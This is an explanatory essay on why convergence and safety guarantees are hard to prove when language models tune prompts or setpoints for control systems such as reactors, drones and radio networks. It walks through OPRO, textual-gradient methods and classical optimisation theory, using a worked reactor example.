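# Why convergence guarantees are hard to establish for prompt-based optimisation by language models in safety-relevant control

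## Language models as optimisers of a control system

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Since about 2023, engineers have used LLMs as optimisers through a method called prompt-based optimisation. They give the model a prompt that describes the problem and lists earlier attempts with their results, ask for a better solution, test it, and repeat the process with the new result added. The prompt changes each round, while the model's weights (the numbers set during training) stay fixed. Researchers have tried this method on drones, radio networks, heating systems and simulated chemical plants.

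A convergence guarantee is a proof that an optimisation process settles on a good result. Control engineers like to have such a proof before they use an algorithm on equipment that can injure people. These proofs are rare for LLMs, and the few that exist rely on assumptions that are hard to check in a real plant. This is partly because of how an LLM produces an answer and partly because of what a control system does with it.

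### How an LLM arrives at a number

The prompt is all the text the LLM reads before answering: instructions, data and any examples of past attempts. Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are chunks of a few characters each. The network then computes a number, the logit, for every token that could come next, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Large Language Model Optimizer for Black-Box Network Management*, write it out:

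P(z) = exp(b_z / α) / Σ exp(b_k / α)

Here b_z is the logit of token z, the sum runs over all candidate tokens k, and α is a setting called the temperature. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the text and runs the network again for the next token.

Suppose an engineer asks a model for a reactor setting and the only possible answers are two tokens, "60" with a logit of 2 and "70" with a logit of 1. At α = 1, the model answers 60 about 73% of the time and 70 the other 27%. The split is 88% to 12% at α = 0.5 and 62% to 38% at α = 2. As α approaches zero, the model gives the more likely answer almost every time. Below, "sampling temperature" always means α, not a physical temperature. At any ordinary sampling temperature, the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs.

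### The plant and the controller underneath

Control engineers call the physical system being controlled the plant. A feedback loop measures the plant, compares the measurement with a target, acts on the difference, called the error, and measures again. A household thermostat does this. Industry mostly uses PID controllers, which set a valve or heater from the present error, the error accumulated so far and how fast the error is changing.

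Few researchers propose discarding conventional controllers. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, consider LLMs unsuitable as direct controllers because their output is random. A model may name a component that does not exist, or specify more cooling than the equipment can deliver. Speed is also a problem. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, found a two-layer arrangement across the recent literature. A fast conventional controller, the inner controller, acts on the plant directly, often many times a second. Above it, an LLM supervisor sets targets or parameters every few seconds or minutes, and the last value stays in force until the next one arrives. LLMs can also write controller code offline or control the equipment directly, but their use as supervisors is the most relevant here.

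### Two ways to optimise with a prompt

"Prompt-based optimisation" covers two easily confused practices. The first improves the wording of an LLM's instructions. An engineer tries a new instruction, measures how well the LLM then does its job, and keeps the wording if it helped. Often another LLM writes the new versions, sometimes guided by written criticism of the old one (a "textual gradient"). The second practice keeps the instructions fixed and improves a setting, such as a power level, a speed or a target temperature. The prompt contains a table of past settings and their scores, from which the LLM proposes the next setting.

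In both practices, the LLM is the proposer, which suggests the next candidate. The selector is the rule that decides which candidates to keep for the next round. Both practices also use a score, which is a candidate's measured performance.

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) popularised the idea with a method that did both, called OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting). Its best-known result is about prompt wording. On a test of grade-school maths problems, one of Google's models of the day scored 71.8% with the stock instruction "Let's think step by step" and 80.2% with an instruction OPRO found, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step".

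Their smaller experiment with numbers is closer to control. The researchers picked a hidden straight line, y = wx + b, and generated 50 noisy points from it. The LLM had to find w and b without seeing the points or the formula for the error, since with the formula it could often have calculated the answer outright. One round went like this:

1. The program takes the pairs (w, b) tried so far, each with its error. At the start there are five random pairs.
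2. It writes a prompt containing the best 20 pairs in order of their error, with a request for a better pair.
3. It sends that same prompt to the LLM eight times. Because of sampling, up to eight different pairs come back.
4. It computes the error of each new pair, adds the results to the record, and starts again.

This loop never calculates a slope. If the table shows the error falling from (8, 7) to (8, 6) to (8, 5), the LLM may well propose (8, 4), and GPT-4 was the most likely of the three models tested to do so. GPT-4 needed 4 rounds on average when the hidden pair was (15, 14), inside the region where the search began, and about 50 when it was (36, −1), well outside that region.

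In the experiments on wording, a sampling temperature of 1.0 worked best. At 0 and 0.5 the LLM often got stuck on one instruction for tens of rounds, and at 1.5 and 2.0 it tended to ignore the record of past attempts. Yang and colleagues also reported that large problems did not fit in the prompt and that the search could stall halfway on problems with bumpy objective functions. In the travelling salesman problem, where the task is to find the shortest round trip through a set of points, all three models solved every ten-point case and none solved a fifty-point case. Those models are long out of date, so these results are poor evidence of how a current model would perform, though the loop itself is still used.

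Lee and colleagues describe how the method would run a radio network. A cloud server holds the LLM and the table of past settings, and sends the proposed transmission powers to the base stations. The base stations broadcast test signals, and phones and other devices send back their measurements of these signals, which serve as the score. The prompt consists of the task, an explanation of the columns, a list of past settings with their rewards, and a request for new rows that differ from all the old ones.

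### A drone over a wildfire

*FRSICL* (Emami, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a scheduler of the same name for a drone that gathers readings from ground sensors in a region at risk of wildfire. The paper tests it in simulation, with ten sensors at random positions in a square 100 metres on a side. The drone follows a fixed route, and the scheduler chooses which sensor to serve next and how fast to fly, up to 15 metres a second. It aims to keep the data fresh, as measured by the age of information, which is the time since a sensor produced the last reading that reached the drone.

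At each time step, the drone queries an LLM on a nearby server. The LLM receives a description of the task in ordinary language, along with the age of each sensor's data, the quality of the radio channel to each sensor, and the drone's position. It outputs the next sensor to visit and a speed. The drone flies to that sensor and broadcasts its identity, the sensor transmits, and the drone checks and acknowledges the packets. The system then logs the decision, the conditions and the resulting performance, mainly the age of the data. For the next decision, it retrieves relevant entries from the log and adds them to the prompt, without retraining the LLM.

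Over a run of 30 steps, FRSICL cut the average age from about 20 to between 5 and 6, while a controller that had learned by trial and error over 2,000 simulated flights stayed between 16 and 18. FRSICL also beat a simple rule that always serves the nearest sensor, but its lead was much smaller with fifteen sensors (14.2 against 15.7) than with five (4.9 against 16.5), which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of "superior scalability".

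Emami and colleagues write that FRSICL "converges" faster than its rival and that it minimises the average age "asymptotically", meaning in the long run. "Converges" here describes the shape of a curve over 30 steps, and they offer no proof of the asymptotic claim. Using these terms loosely is common in the field, but a reader from control theory will read both as stronger claims than they are.

In OPRO, the hidden line stays the same however many guesses the LLM makes, whereas each decision in the drone task moves the drone and makes the data from every sensor it skipped older. The next score is therefore for a slightly different problem.

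### A reactor with one number to choose

An invented example, much simpler than the drone, will serve from here on. An LLM supervisor looks after a chemical reactor. Once a minute it sets a temperature target, u, and an inner controller works the heating to follow it. If x is the reactor's temperature now, the temperature a minute later is

x(next) = 0.9x + 0.1u

Subtracting u from both sides turns the right-hand side into 0.9(x − u), so the gap between temperature and target shrinks by a tenth every minute. Starting from 50 degrees with a target of 60, the reactor reaches 51, then 51.9, then 52.7, and comes within one degree of the target after 22 minutes.

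Suppose the right temperature for a reactor is 60 degrees. Prompt A leads the LLM to choose 60, while prompt B, which might differ by a few words, leads it to choose 70. Assume for now that each prompt gives the same answer every time. An engineer can optimise the wording by rewriting B until it becomes A, or optimise the temperature setting by keeping the wording fixed and showing the LLM a table of past targets with their scores, in the hope that its next proposal will be closer to 60.

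In this plant, the temperature settles at whatever target is held constant. It settles at 70 as reliably as at 60, so a proof that the temperature converges does not help determine whether the target was right.

Researchers have built systems with this structure. Vyas and colleagues provide a simulated stirred-tank reactor in which conventional loops hold the process steady and an LLM adjusts the loops' targets after a fault. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) reports a bench experiment with two small electric heaters, in which LLM agents tried to hold the average temperature at a target while something cooled one heater. The invented reactor's equation is a textbook simplification. It has the same kind of gradual lag as a stirred tank in *Toward Engineering AGI* (2025), a set of engineering design tasks for LLMs, but leaves out that tank's pure delay.

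### Why engineers want this, and why safety makes it harder

Most optimisation methods with strong guarantees need a formula for the quantity they optimise, or at least its gradient, and often there is no such formula. Lee and colleagues point out that accurate models of future radio networks are unavailable for many services, though engineers can still try a setting and measure the result. Older methods, such as genetic algorithms and reinforcement learning, can also work from measurements alone, but engineers must retune them for each network, and reinforcement learning needs training runs. An LLM can instead start from a page of text. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which an LLM controlled a building's heating and cooling using a stated objective, a few examples and the current sensor readings, and performed about as well as a controller trained by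 reinforcement learning.

LLMs are also attractive in process plants because much of what operators know is recorded in diagrams, procedures and lists of interlocks (the automatic rules that block dangerous actions). When a fault occurs that nobody planned for, an LLM can at least read these documents.

The method Lee and colleagues describe still requires somebody to write the prompt, pick the sampling temperature and decide how many past attempts to show the model. In the OPRO experiments, such choices affected the outcome, so Lee and colleagues go too far when they write that the method needs no human intervention.

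The lack of a convergence guarantee would matter little if the worst outcome were a wrong answer to a maths problem. A poor instruction in OPRO's search uses a little computing time before the program drops it from the list. In a plant, somebody may have to run a setting on real equipment to find out that it is poor. If the reactor is at 60 degrees and Prompt B takes over for an hour, the temperature will be very nearly 70 by the end of that hour, whatever the selector decides afterwards.

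*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026), the most detailed recent test of LLM supervisors, illustrates how they can be useful without their performance being assured. Vyas and Mercangöz simulated faults in a plant that turns isopropanol into acetone, using twenty scenarios. The plant had eight conventional control loops and, separate from them, eleven safety functions that the LLM agents could not override. With no agent, the plant stopped in 18 scenarios. With agents built on three of the four LLMs tested, and with a check on each proposed action, it stopped in 5 to 8. This is a large improvement, and 5 may be close to the best possible, because in four scenarios no single action would have saved the run. The results for the fourth and smallest LLM are more worrying, because an engineer could not have predicted them from the design. The plant stopped in 13 scenarios when nothing checked that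 LLM's proposals, 7 when fixed rules checked them, and 15 when an LLM checked them.

In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. Older statistical methods have worked in industrial plants for years, but the document concentrates on machine learning, LLMs and AI agents because these bring "more complex safety and security considerations". Marcus Fowler, an executive at the security firm Darktrace Federal, told SC Media that the document urges caution about letting LLMs take the lead in safety decisions because they are unpredictable and hard to explain.

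Control engineers have long expected a mathematical argument that an aircraft, power grid or reactor will stay within bounds under every disturbance in a stated class, including disturbances nobody has tested. Tests on twenty scenarios, or on thirty steps of a simulated flight, cannot provide such an argument. Du and Chan, who reviewed LLMs in networked control, robotics and multi-agent systems, call the widespread lack of formal stability proofs the field's central open problem.

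## What a convergence guarantee would have to say

Applied to an LLM that tunes a plant, the word "converges" can mean at least five things:

1. Settling: from some round onwards, the prompt no longer changes.
2. Optimality: the score approaches the best that any candidate could reach.
3. A deadline: the score gets that close within a number of trials that somebody can state beforehand.
4. Boundedness: the plant's state stays within some finite range.
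5. Safety: the plant never enters an unsafe state, even during the search.

Research on prompt wording often uses "convergence" in a weaker sense than any of these. In *DLPO*, a study of textual gradients, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) treat a run as converged when its accuracy curve levels off. On a set of school maths problems, their runs with different random seeds ended at widely different accuracies, with a reported variance of 20.8% at the final step. If the curves level off at different accuracies, most of the runs have missed the best attainable score.

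The reactor example shows that some of the five claims can hold while others fail. Suppose that any temperature above 65 degrees is unsafe. If the search starts from Prompt B (target 70) and the LLM never proposes Prompt A (target 60), the prompt settles permanently on an unsafe target. A reactor that starts at 60 degrees passes 65 in the seventh minute and approaches 70. Its temperature is bounded and converges, but the result is neither optimal nor safe.

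Elitist selection, which always keeps the best-scoring candidate found so far, does not prevent this. It ensures that the best recorded score never falls, so if scores have an upper bound, the best score always converges. This is true even of a search that never gets past Prompt B.

A search can be optimal without settling. If two wordings both lead to 60, it can harmlessly alternate between them forever. A search can also be optimal and meet a deadline without being safe. A program could try every whole-degree target from 50 to 80 for an hour each and keep the best. With exact measurements, it is certain to find 60 within 31 hours, but the target is above the safety limit for fifteen of those hours. If an engineer instead fixes the target at 55, the reactor is settled, bounded and safe but never reaches its best score.

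Boundedness depends mostly on the plant. Each new reactor temperature is a weighted average of the old temperature and the target, so if every target lies between 50 and 80, a temperature that starts in that range stays there, even if the LLM picks targets at random. If the reaction instead heats itself faster than the cooling can remove the heat, so that x(next) = 1.1x − 0.1u, the gap between temperature and target grows by a tenth every minute. With the correct target of 60 and a start at 61 degrees, the equation gives 364 degrees after an hour. Du and Chan approach boundedness through input-to-state stability (bounded disturbances keep the state within a bound that grows with their size), and call their argument for LLM supervisors "a design template, not a theorem".

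### A guarantee that covers most of the list

Some conventional optimisers have a theorem that combines optimality, a deadline and safety. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, tune controllers by fitting a statistical model to past trials and testing only settings that the model rates as safe. The user picks an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ, and a formula gives a number of trials n*. With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting the algorithm tries meets every safety constraint, and after n* trials its best setting is within ε of the best one it could reach safely. This comparison excludes any better setting that the algorithm could reach only by crossing an unsafe region.

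The theorem needs at least one setting that the engineer already knows is safe. It also needs limits on the measurement noise and on how irregular the performance and safety functions can be.

These premises are hard to meet even without an LLM. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, report that, as far as they know, all earlier implementations of this family of algorithms replaced the proved uncertainty bound with a rule of thumb, usually a constant such as 2, which voids the safety guarantee. The proved bound needs a number describing the unknown function's irregularity, and engineers have no established way to calculate it. In numerical experiments, both the rule of thumb and a wrong value for that number led to safety violations. Their alternative requires only a limit on the noise and a limit on how steeply performance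 changes with the setting, which an engineer can sometimes get from physics.

### Eventually, or by a stated trial

An asymptotic guarantee describes what happens as the number of trials grows without end. A finite-time guarantee puts a number on it. Kontoyiannis and Meyn (2026), in *Fast PAC Global Optimization via Restarted Langevin*, use the standard form, for a cost f that the search tries to make small:

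P( f(result) − f(best) > ε ) ≤ δ

A convergence guarantee means that the chance of ending more than ε from the best is at most δ. The time an algorithm needs to achieve this, as a function of ε and δ, measures how good the algorithm is.

Suppose that in each round the LLM generates Prompt A with probability p, independently of the other rounds, and that the selector always identifies it. For any p above zero, A eventually appears with probability one. Reaching a 95% chance that A has appeared takes 299 rounds if p is 1 in 100, and 29,956 rounds if p is 1 in 10,000. The asymptotic guarantee is the same in both cases, so an engineer who does not know p cannot tell which one applies.

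On a real reactor, each round might be an hour of operation. If every proposal other than A is Prompt B and p is 1 in 100, the reactor will spend 99 hours on average with its target at 70 before A first appears. The asymptotic theorem holds despite this delay, and would hold even if the vessel burst in the first hour, because the mathematics does not include vessel failure. The limit of a sequence does not depend on its first million terms, and a plant will never run more than a tiny part of the sequence, so a limit is very weak evidence about how equipment will behave.

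Simulated annealing, a random search that accepts worse candidates less and less often, has the same problem in an extreme form. *Simulated Annealing* (2007) explains that, on a continuous range of settings, the search reaches the exact optimum with probability one in the limit, yet after any finite number of steps the probability of being exactly there is usually zero. Asking only for a result within ε avoids this problem, but the search can still take very long. Kontoyiannis and Meyn estimate that the running time grows roughly as (1/δ)^(E/ε), where E reflects the height of the barriers between good regions. With δ = 0.05 and E = 1, that is 400 units of time for ε = 0.5 and 160,000 for ε = 0.25. Their own method explores at random and then follows the slope downhill from the best point found. The time needed for the extra accuracy then grows only as the logarithm of 1/ε, but the method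 requires a slope to follow.

Long searches are tolerable when a computer scores the candidates. In *Purely Agent-Driven Black-Box Optimization for Biological Design* (2026), LLM agents searching for molecules took about 100 hours to make 20,000 evaluations. At an hour each, 20,000 reactor trials would take more than two years. Every trial also wears the plant, as Fiedler and colleagues point out.

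A convergence guarantee needs premises, however clever the search. *Lectures on Optimization* (Chewi, 2026) gives a classical lower bound for the case where all that is known about the score is that it cannot change faster than a rate L. With d settings, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, any deterministic algorithm needs at least (L/2ε)^d trials in the worst case to reach accuracy ε, with L/2ε rounded down. For an accuracy of a twentieth of L, that is 10 trials for one setting and a million for six. Variants of the result cover randomised algorithms. An LLM may do far better on an ordinary reactor, since its training data include a great deal about reactors, but a worst-case guarantee cannot rely on that.

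### Gradient descent, and what breaks it

Gradient descent measures the slope of the cost at the current setting and takes a step downhill. Let the reactor's cost be f(u) = (u − 60)², which is zero at the right target and has slope f′(u) = 2(u − 60). The rule is

u(next) = u − h · f′(u)

where h is the step size. A function is β-smooth if its slope exists everywhere, varies continuously and rises by no more than β for each unit of u. Here β is 2. The descent lemma is the basic theorem of the subject. If f is β-smooth and h is at most 1/β, then

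f(u(next)) ≤ f(u) − (h/2) · f′(u)²

With h = 0.1 and a starting target of 70, the slope is 20, so the target moves down by 2 degrees, to 68. The cost falls from 100 to 64, a drop of 36, and the lemma guaranteed a drop of at least 20. The next targets are 66.4, 65.1 and 64.1. Each step removes a fifth of the remaining gap, so the target is within half a degree of 60 after 14 steps. This is a finite-time guarantee of optimality, but the first four targets were above the safety limit.

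With h = 1 the target alternates between 70 and 50 forever, and with h = 1.1 it goes from 70 to 48, 74.4 and 42.7, with each swing wider than the last. Step sizes between 0.5 and 1 work in this example, so the lemma's condition is stricter than necessary. But an engineer who does not know β cannot tell which step sizes will work.

Smoothness matters because the slope of a smooth cost flattens near the best point, which makes the steps shrink. If the cost is the distance |u − 60|, the slope keeps a magnitude of 1 right up to the corner at u = 60. A search with h = 4 that starts at 70 goes to 66, 62 and 58, then alternates between 62 and 58 forever.

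Errors in the measured slope make the search settle at the wrong temperature if they are consistently too high or too low. If every reading is 10 too low, the search settles at 65 degrees instead of 60. A moving objective can also leave the search permanently behind. If the best temperature rises by one degree per step, perhaps because a catalyst is ageing, the search ends up staying 5 degrees behind it.

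The calculation also assumed that the cost depends only on the target. Suppose instead that the reactor starts at 50 degrees and the engineer reads the cost from its actual temperature after one minute. A target of 150 brings the reactor to exactly 60 in that minute, so an optimiser with no record of the starting temperature would score 150 as the perfect setting.

Even when all its premises hold, the descent lemma guarantees only that the slope approaches zero. If the cost had a second, shallower dip at 75, a search that started at 80 could stop there. Ruling this out requires another premise, usually convexity. For a smooth curve, convexity means that the slope never decreases as u increases.

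### Contractions, noisy steps and Lyapunov functions

The contraction theorem replaces slopes with distances. Let T be the rule that turns one state into the next. If there is a number q below 1 such that

distance( T(x), T(y) ) ≤ q · distance(x, y)

for every pair of states x and y, then repeating T leads from any start to one and the same resting point, and the remaining distance shrinks by at least the factor q each time. (The space of states must also have no gaps where a limit ought to be.) The reactor with a constant target is a contraction with q = 0.9, which is why it came within a degree of its target in 22 minutes. The theorem needs a single fixed rule and a way of measuring distance, and it does not establish that the resting point is a good one.

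Stochastic approximation deals with noise. Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro introduced it in 1951, and its basic idea is to shrink the steps over time. If h_k is the size of step k, the classical condition is

Σ h_k = ∞ and Σ h_k² < ∞

The first sum lets the search travel any distance, and the second keeps the accumulated noise finite. Steps of 1/k satisfy both. Steps of 1/k² shrink so fast that the search can stall before it reaches the optimum. With a constant step, noise keeps moving the estimate. If h = 0.1 and slope readings are typically off by 10, the reactor's target keeps varying by about 1.7 degrees around 60.

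Given such steps, the setting converges to the right value with probability one if the noise averages to zero whatever has happened before, its variance does not grow too fast with distance from the goal, and the average step points towards the goal. *Formalization of a Stochastic Approximation Theorem* (2022) presents a computer-checked proof of a more general version of this theorem. In *Almost Sure Convergence of Nonlinear Stochastic Approximation*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) show that, with finite-variance noise, steps that shrink like 1/k^0.6 always work, and they construct a case in which steps that shrink like 1/√k fail. In practice, the scale of the steps is hard to choose. *Fast Compute for ML Optimization* (2026) notes that the constants depend on the problem and that a poor choice makes the search diverge or stagnate. As the steps shrink, the search also becomes less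 able to follow a moving objective.

A Lyapunov function is a kind of energy measure for the system. It is a function V that is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step:

V(x(next)) ≤ (1 − c) · V(x), with c between 0 and 1

For the reactor, V = (x − u)² works because it falls to 0.81 of its value each minute. Of the four classical routes, only this one leads directly to boundedness and safety. Since V never rises, a reactor that starts within 5 degrees of a constant target stays within 5 degrees of it. To use the argument, an engineer must observe the state and know the plant well enough to check the inequality everywhere. If the LLM changes the target from 60 to 70 while the reactor is at 60, V jumps from 0 to 100, and the argument has to start again from that value.

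### What a prompt search has to offer

The classical routes to a convergence proof fit prompt-based optimisation badly. Chewi's theorems cover only continuous settings, but a prompt is a string of separate symbols. Chacón Sartori, Rodríguez-Corominas and Blum (2026), in *From Hand-Crafted to LLM-Based Variation Operators in Metaheuristics*, point out that an LLM's proposals come with no fixed measure of distance in meaning, and warn that an LLM-based search does not inherit the formal properties of the older methods it resembles. Lee and colleagues did prove a convergence theorem for an LLM optimiser, by treating it as a Markov chain (a random process whose next state depends only on its present one).

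Some prompt problems do have a rough counterpart to smoothness. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, measured how different in meaning two prompts could be before their accuracies became unrelated. The range was short on two of three tasks and about four times as long on the third. They also tuned a mental-health chatbot through eight rounds of live tests. Adding up the winners' measured gains suggested a 29.4% improvement in the share of users who returned the next day, but correcting for having picked the winners by their noisy scores reduced the estimate to 13.2%.

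| Premise | What it does in the proofs | What prompt-based optimisation supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | Makes the slope a reliable guide over a short step | No slope for wording, and similarity in meaning predicts accuracy well on some tasks and poorly on others (Zhu and colleagues). A numerical setting may have a smooth score, but usually nobody knows β. |
| Known step size | Prevents overshooting and, if it shrinks, averages out noise | One update can make a prompt look entirely different. Peng and colleagues cap the number of sentences edited per step, which does not cap the change in behaviour. |
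| Unbiased noise | Lets errors cancel over many steps | Repeated tests of one fixed prompt can be unbiased. The score of a winner picked from several noisy candidates is biased upwards. |
| Fixed objective | Gives the search one point to converge to | Often missing in live use: plants wear, and the chatbot app changed while Zhu and colleagues were tuning it. |
| Observable state | Lets an engineer check that V falls, and compare trials fairly | The prompt contains selected measurements and past scores, which may leave out the condition the plant was in when each trial began. |

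## Why text edits do not behave like gradient steps

A slope measures how a score responds to smaller and smaller changes in a setting. An engineer can raise the reactor's target temperature by one degree, a tenth of a degree or a hundredth, and the change in score per degree approaches a fixed number. The smallest edit to a prompt adds, deletes or replaces one token. Replacing "below" with "above" has no intermediate step at which to measure the score, so the score has no derivative with respect to the prompt, however smoothly the plant behaves.

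### A space without small steps

Suppose the LLM supervisor's prompt contains the sentence "Keep the target below 65 degrees". Changing "below" to "above" alters one word and sends the reactor into the unsafe region. Rewriting the whole paragraph in a more formal style alters nearly every word and may leave the target at 60. The number of changed words is therefore a poor measure of distance. Distance in meaning is better, but the "below" and "above" sentences can also look similar by that measure because they share a subject. A control engineer cares about the difference in behaviour, which can only be learned by running both prompts, but the contraction theorem needs a distance that is known beforehand.

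*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) collects measurements of how much wording matters. In one study, accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. In another, the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model, were 45 points apart. The effect of an edit is also hard to predict. *Promptception* (2025) reports that telling Gemini 1.5 Pro to act as a careless student cut its accuracy on a test with images by 40%. Telling it to act as a professor of computer vision also lowered its accuracy slightly.

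Most of these models are old. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, compared 50 open models and found that sensitivity was lower in larger models, in models with supervised fine-tuning, and when the prompt included worked examples. But *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) still lists minor spelling errors among the changes that can alter an LLM's output. Lower average sensitivity also does not establish the descent lemma's β, because β must hold for every edit and even one bad edit in a thousand can violate it.

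The search space is also enormous. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10^100 possible twenty-token prompts. Zhu and colleagues point out that no method searches all of them. The proposer writes coherent instructions, and only a few choices within those matter much, such as which instructions to include and which examples to give. This helps explain why prompt search often works, but it does not give the search a gradient to follow.

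### Answer, criticism, revision

Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, proposed a substitute for the slope: written criticism. One round of their method, ProTeGi, goes like this:

1. The program runs the current prompt on 64 examples and collects the wrong answers.
2. It shows an LLM the prompt and four of the errors, and asks why the prompt could have led to them. Each reason is a textual gradient.
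3. It gives the LLM one of these reasons and asks for an improved prompt.
4. It asks for paraphrases of the new prompts, to have more candidates.
5. It tests a sample of the candidates and keeps the best four for the next round.

Gradient descent steps against the slope. Similarly, in ProTeGi the criticism describes what is wrong and the revision is supposed to do the opposite. But nothing in ProTeGi corresponds to the step size h. Pryzant and colleagues let the LLM decide how large an edit to make, and call this an "adaptive" step size.

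An example from Pryzant and colleagues shows how far a single step can go. The starting prompt asked an LLM to detect jailbreaks, which are attempts to get past an AI system's protections. The LLM missed a message that asked for child grooming techniques, supposedly for a school project. The criticism was that the prompt focused too narrowly on jailbreaks, and the revised prompt asked whether a message was related to child grooming, which is a different task. Still, ProTeGi improved on the starting prompts by 15.3% on average over four classification tasks. Its scores peaked after about three steps, which they attribute to overfitting or a local optimum.

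*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to systems in which several LLM calls feed into each other. In calculus, if a prompt affects an answer and the answer affects a score, the chain rule multiplies the two slopes to get the effect of the prompt on the score. TextGrad replaces each slope with an LLM call. The first call criticises the answer based on its evaluation, and the second criticises the prompt based on the first criticism. A third call then rewrites the prompt. In one example, accuracy on a reasoning task rose from 77.8% to 91.9%. The paper calls these criticisms gradients, but describes the term as a metaphor.

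In the reactor example, suppose Prompt B has led the supervisor to choose a target of 70, and the criticism is that this is too high. The criticism is correct and gives the right direction, but the revised prompt may lead to a target of 66, 60 or 40. No equivalent of the descent lemma guarantees that the cost will fall.

Long chains make this worse. Multiplying any number of correct slopes gives a correct slope, but *Textual Equilibrium Propagation for Deep Compound AI Systems* (2026) describes how written criticism grows exponentially in length as it passes back through many LLM calls, until it may no longer fit in a prompt. Summarising it at each stage keeps it short but removes the detail that made it useful.

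### Testing the gradient hypothesis

*Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests the gradient hypothesis, which holds that an LLM's feedback behaves like a gradient and that the chain rule applies to it. If the hypothesis were true, training on wrong answers should seriously harm performance, and training for a long time on a few questions should overfit the prompt to those questions.

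Melcer and colleagues used three sets of problems: GPQA Diamond, which contains 198 expert-level science questions; Web of Lies, which contains logic puzzles about who is telling the truth; and Multistep Arithmetic, which uses invented operators. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet throughout. Each run took ten steps, with three training questions per step. In "naive" runs, each new prompt replaced the old one whatever its quality. In "validated" runs, the program wrote three new prompts per step and adopted the best only if it scored higher than the old prompt on 50 separate questions. They ran 30 trials of each naive configuration but only 5 of each validated one, because validation was expensive.

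To simulate a wrong objective, they replaced every correct training answer with an incorrect one, for example by adding a random whole number to an arithmetic result. Accuracy on the test questions did not fall significantly in any of twelve comparisons. In the reactor example, this would be like following the slope of a cost curve with its minimum at 75 degrees and still ending at 60.

Leaving out the answers hurt performance in the naive runs on Web of Lies (p = 0.0022 for one method and below 0.0001 for the other), so wrong answers were better than none there. Melcer and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the process mostly improves general habits, such as reasoning step by step or keeping answers within the length limit, and rarely learns anything from a particular question.

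Melcer and colleagues tested whether the chain-rule structure matters by comparing the three-call method with a single request to rewrite the prompt in view of the evaluation. They found a significant difference only in the naive runs on Web of Lies, where the three-call method did better (p = 0.0037, against a threshold of 0.025). The single request may have been better on Multistep Arithmetic, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.030).

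In a run of 100 steps on the same 30 questions, accuracy on those questions was about the same after ten passes as after one. Ordinary gradient descent would keep improving on them while its test accuracy stalled or fell. When the training answers were wrong, the optimisation did not produce a prompt that elicited them.

For a large effect (a difference of 0.8 standard deviations), each wrong-answer comparison had a statistical power, or chance of detecting a real effect, of 0.79 in the naive runs and 0.12 in the validated runs. If wrong answers did large damage in all four configurations tested on a dataset, the chance of detecting it in at least one would be 0.96. These null results are therefore good evidence against the catastrophic damage that the gradient hypothesis predicts. They are weak evidence against moderate damage and come from one model, so they do not show that the quality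 of the training data is unimportant.

A follow-up experiment suggests that the gains come mainly from having more chances to find a good prompt, as in a random search with a selector. On Web of Lies, with an LLM critic providing the evaluation, choosing among five new prompts at each step clearly beat naive replacement (p = 0.0014), but writing only one new prompt and rejecting it if it was worse did not (p = 0.44).

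One of the best prompts found for the Web of Lies puzzles contains a false instruction, that the puzzles always have definite answers. In fact, "unknown" is sometimes the right answer, though it is usually a sign that the LLM has given up. The instruction arose after an LLM critic wrongly declared that a puzzle with no full solution had one, and the next criticism generalised from this. Accuracy went up. A reactor supervisor could in the same way acquire the instruction that sensor readings are always reliable, if sensor faults were rare in its tests, and its score would improve until a sensor failed.

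### Feedback helps all the same

Written criticism still helps. In the same experiments, prompts that an LLM revised using feedback did better than prompts it revised without feedback, by a significant margin on Web of Lies and Multistep Arithmetic. Zhu and colleagues compared three search methods of increasing sophistication on three benchmarks. The simplest gave an LLM a summary of the current prompt's errors and asked for random variations. On a task with financial formulas, it raised accuracy from 67.5% to 85.5%, while the most sophisticated method, in which several agents wrote code to analyse the errors, reached 86.5%. On another task, the simplest method was the best of the three. Telling the LLM about the errors seems to matter more than the sophistication of the search method.

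In gradient descent, averaging over more examples makes the slope estimate more accurate, but more data does not steady text edits in the same way. Ding, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Textual Gradients via Sampling-Based Momentum*, ran TextGrad on algebra problems and showed the critic all the training examples at once. Accuracy fell once there were more than about 50 examples, although they still fitted in the prompt. With five examples at a time, the method could use more data, but its results were erratic. In one run, the prompt at step 56 scored more than 20 points higher than the prompt at step 24. They saw no steady convergence at any batch size.

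Ding and colleagues name their remedy after momentum, which in gradient descent carries over part of the previous steps to smooth out noise. They keep a record of past prompts with their average validation scores and draw five at random, favouring those with higher scores. They then test these on a fresh batch and revise the best one. This raised TextGrad's average over six benchmarks from 73.0% to 74.1%, and a variant that switches between past prompts while writing the new one reached 74.6%. Elitist selection, which always returns to the best-scoring prompt, gave only 72.4%. The gains are real but small, and they come from better selection of prompts rather than from making the criticism more like a gradient.

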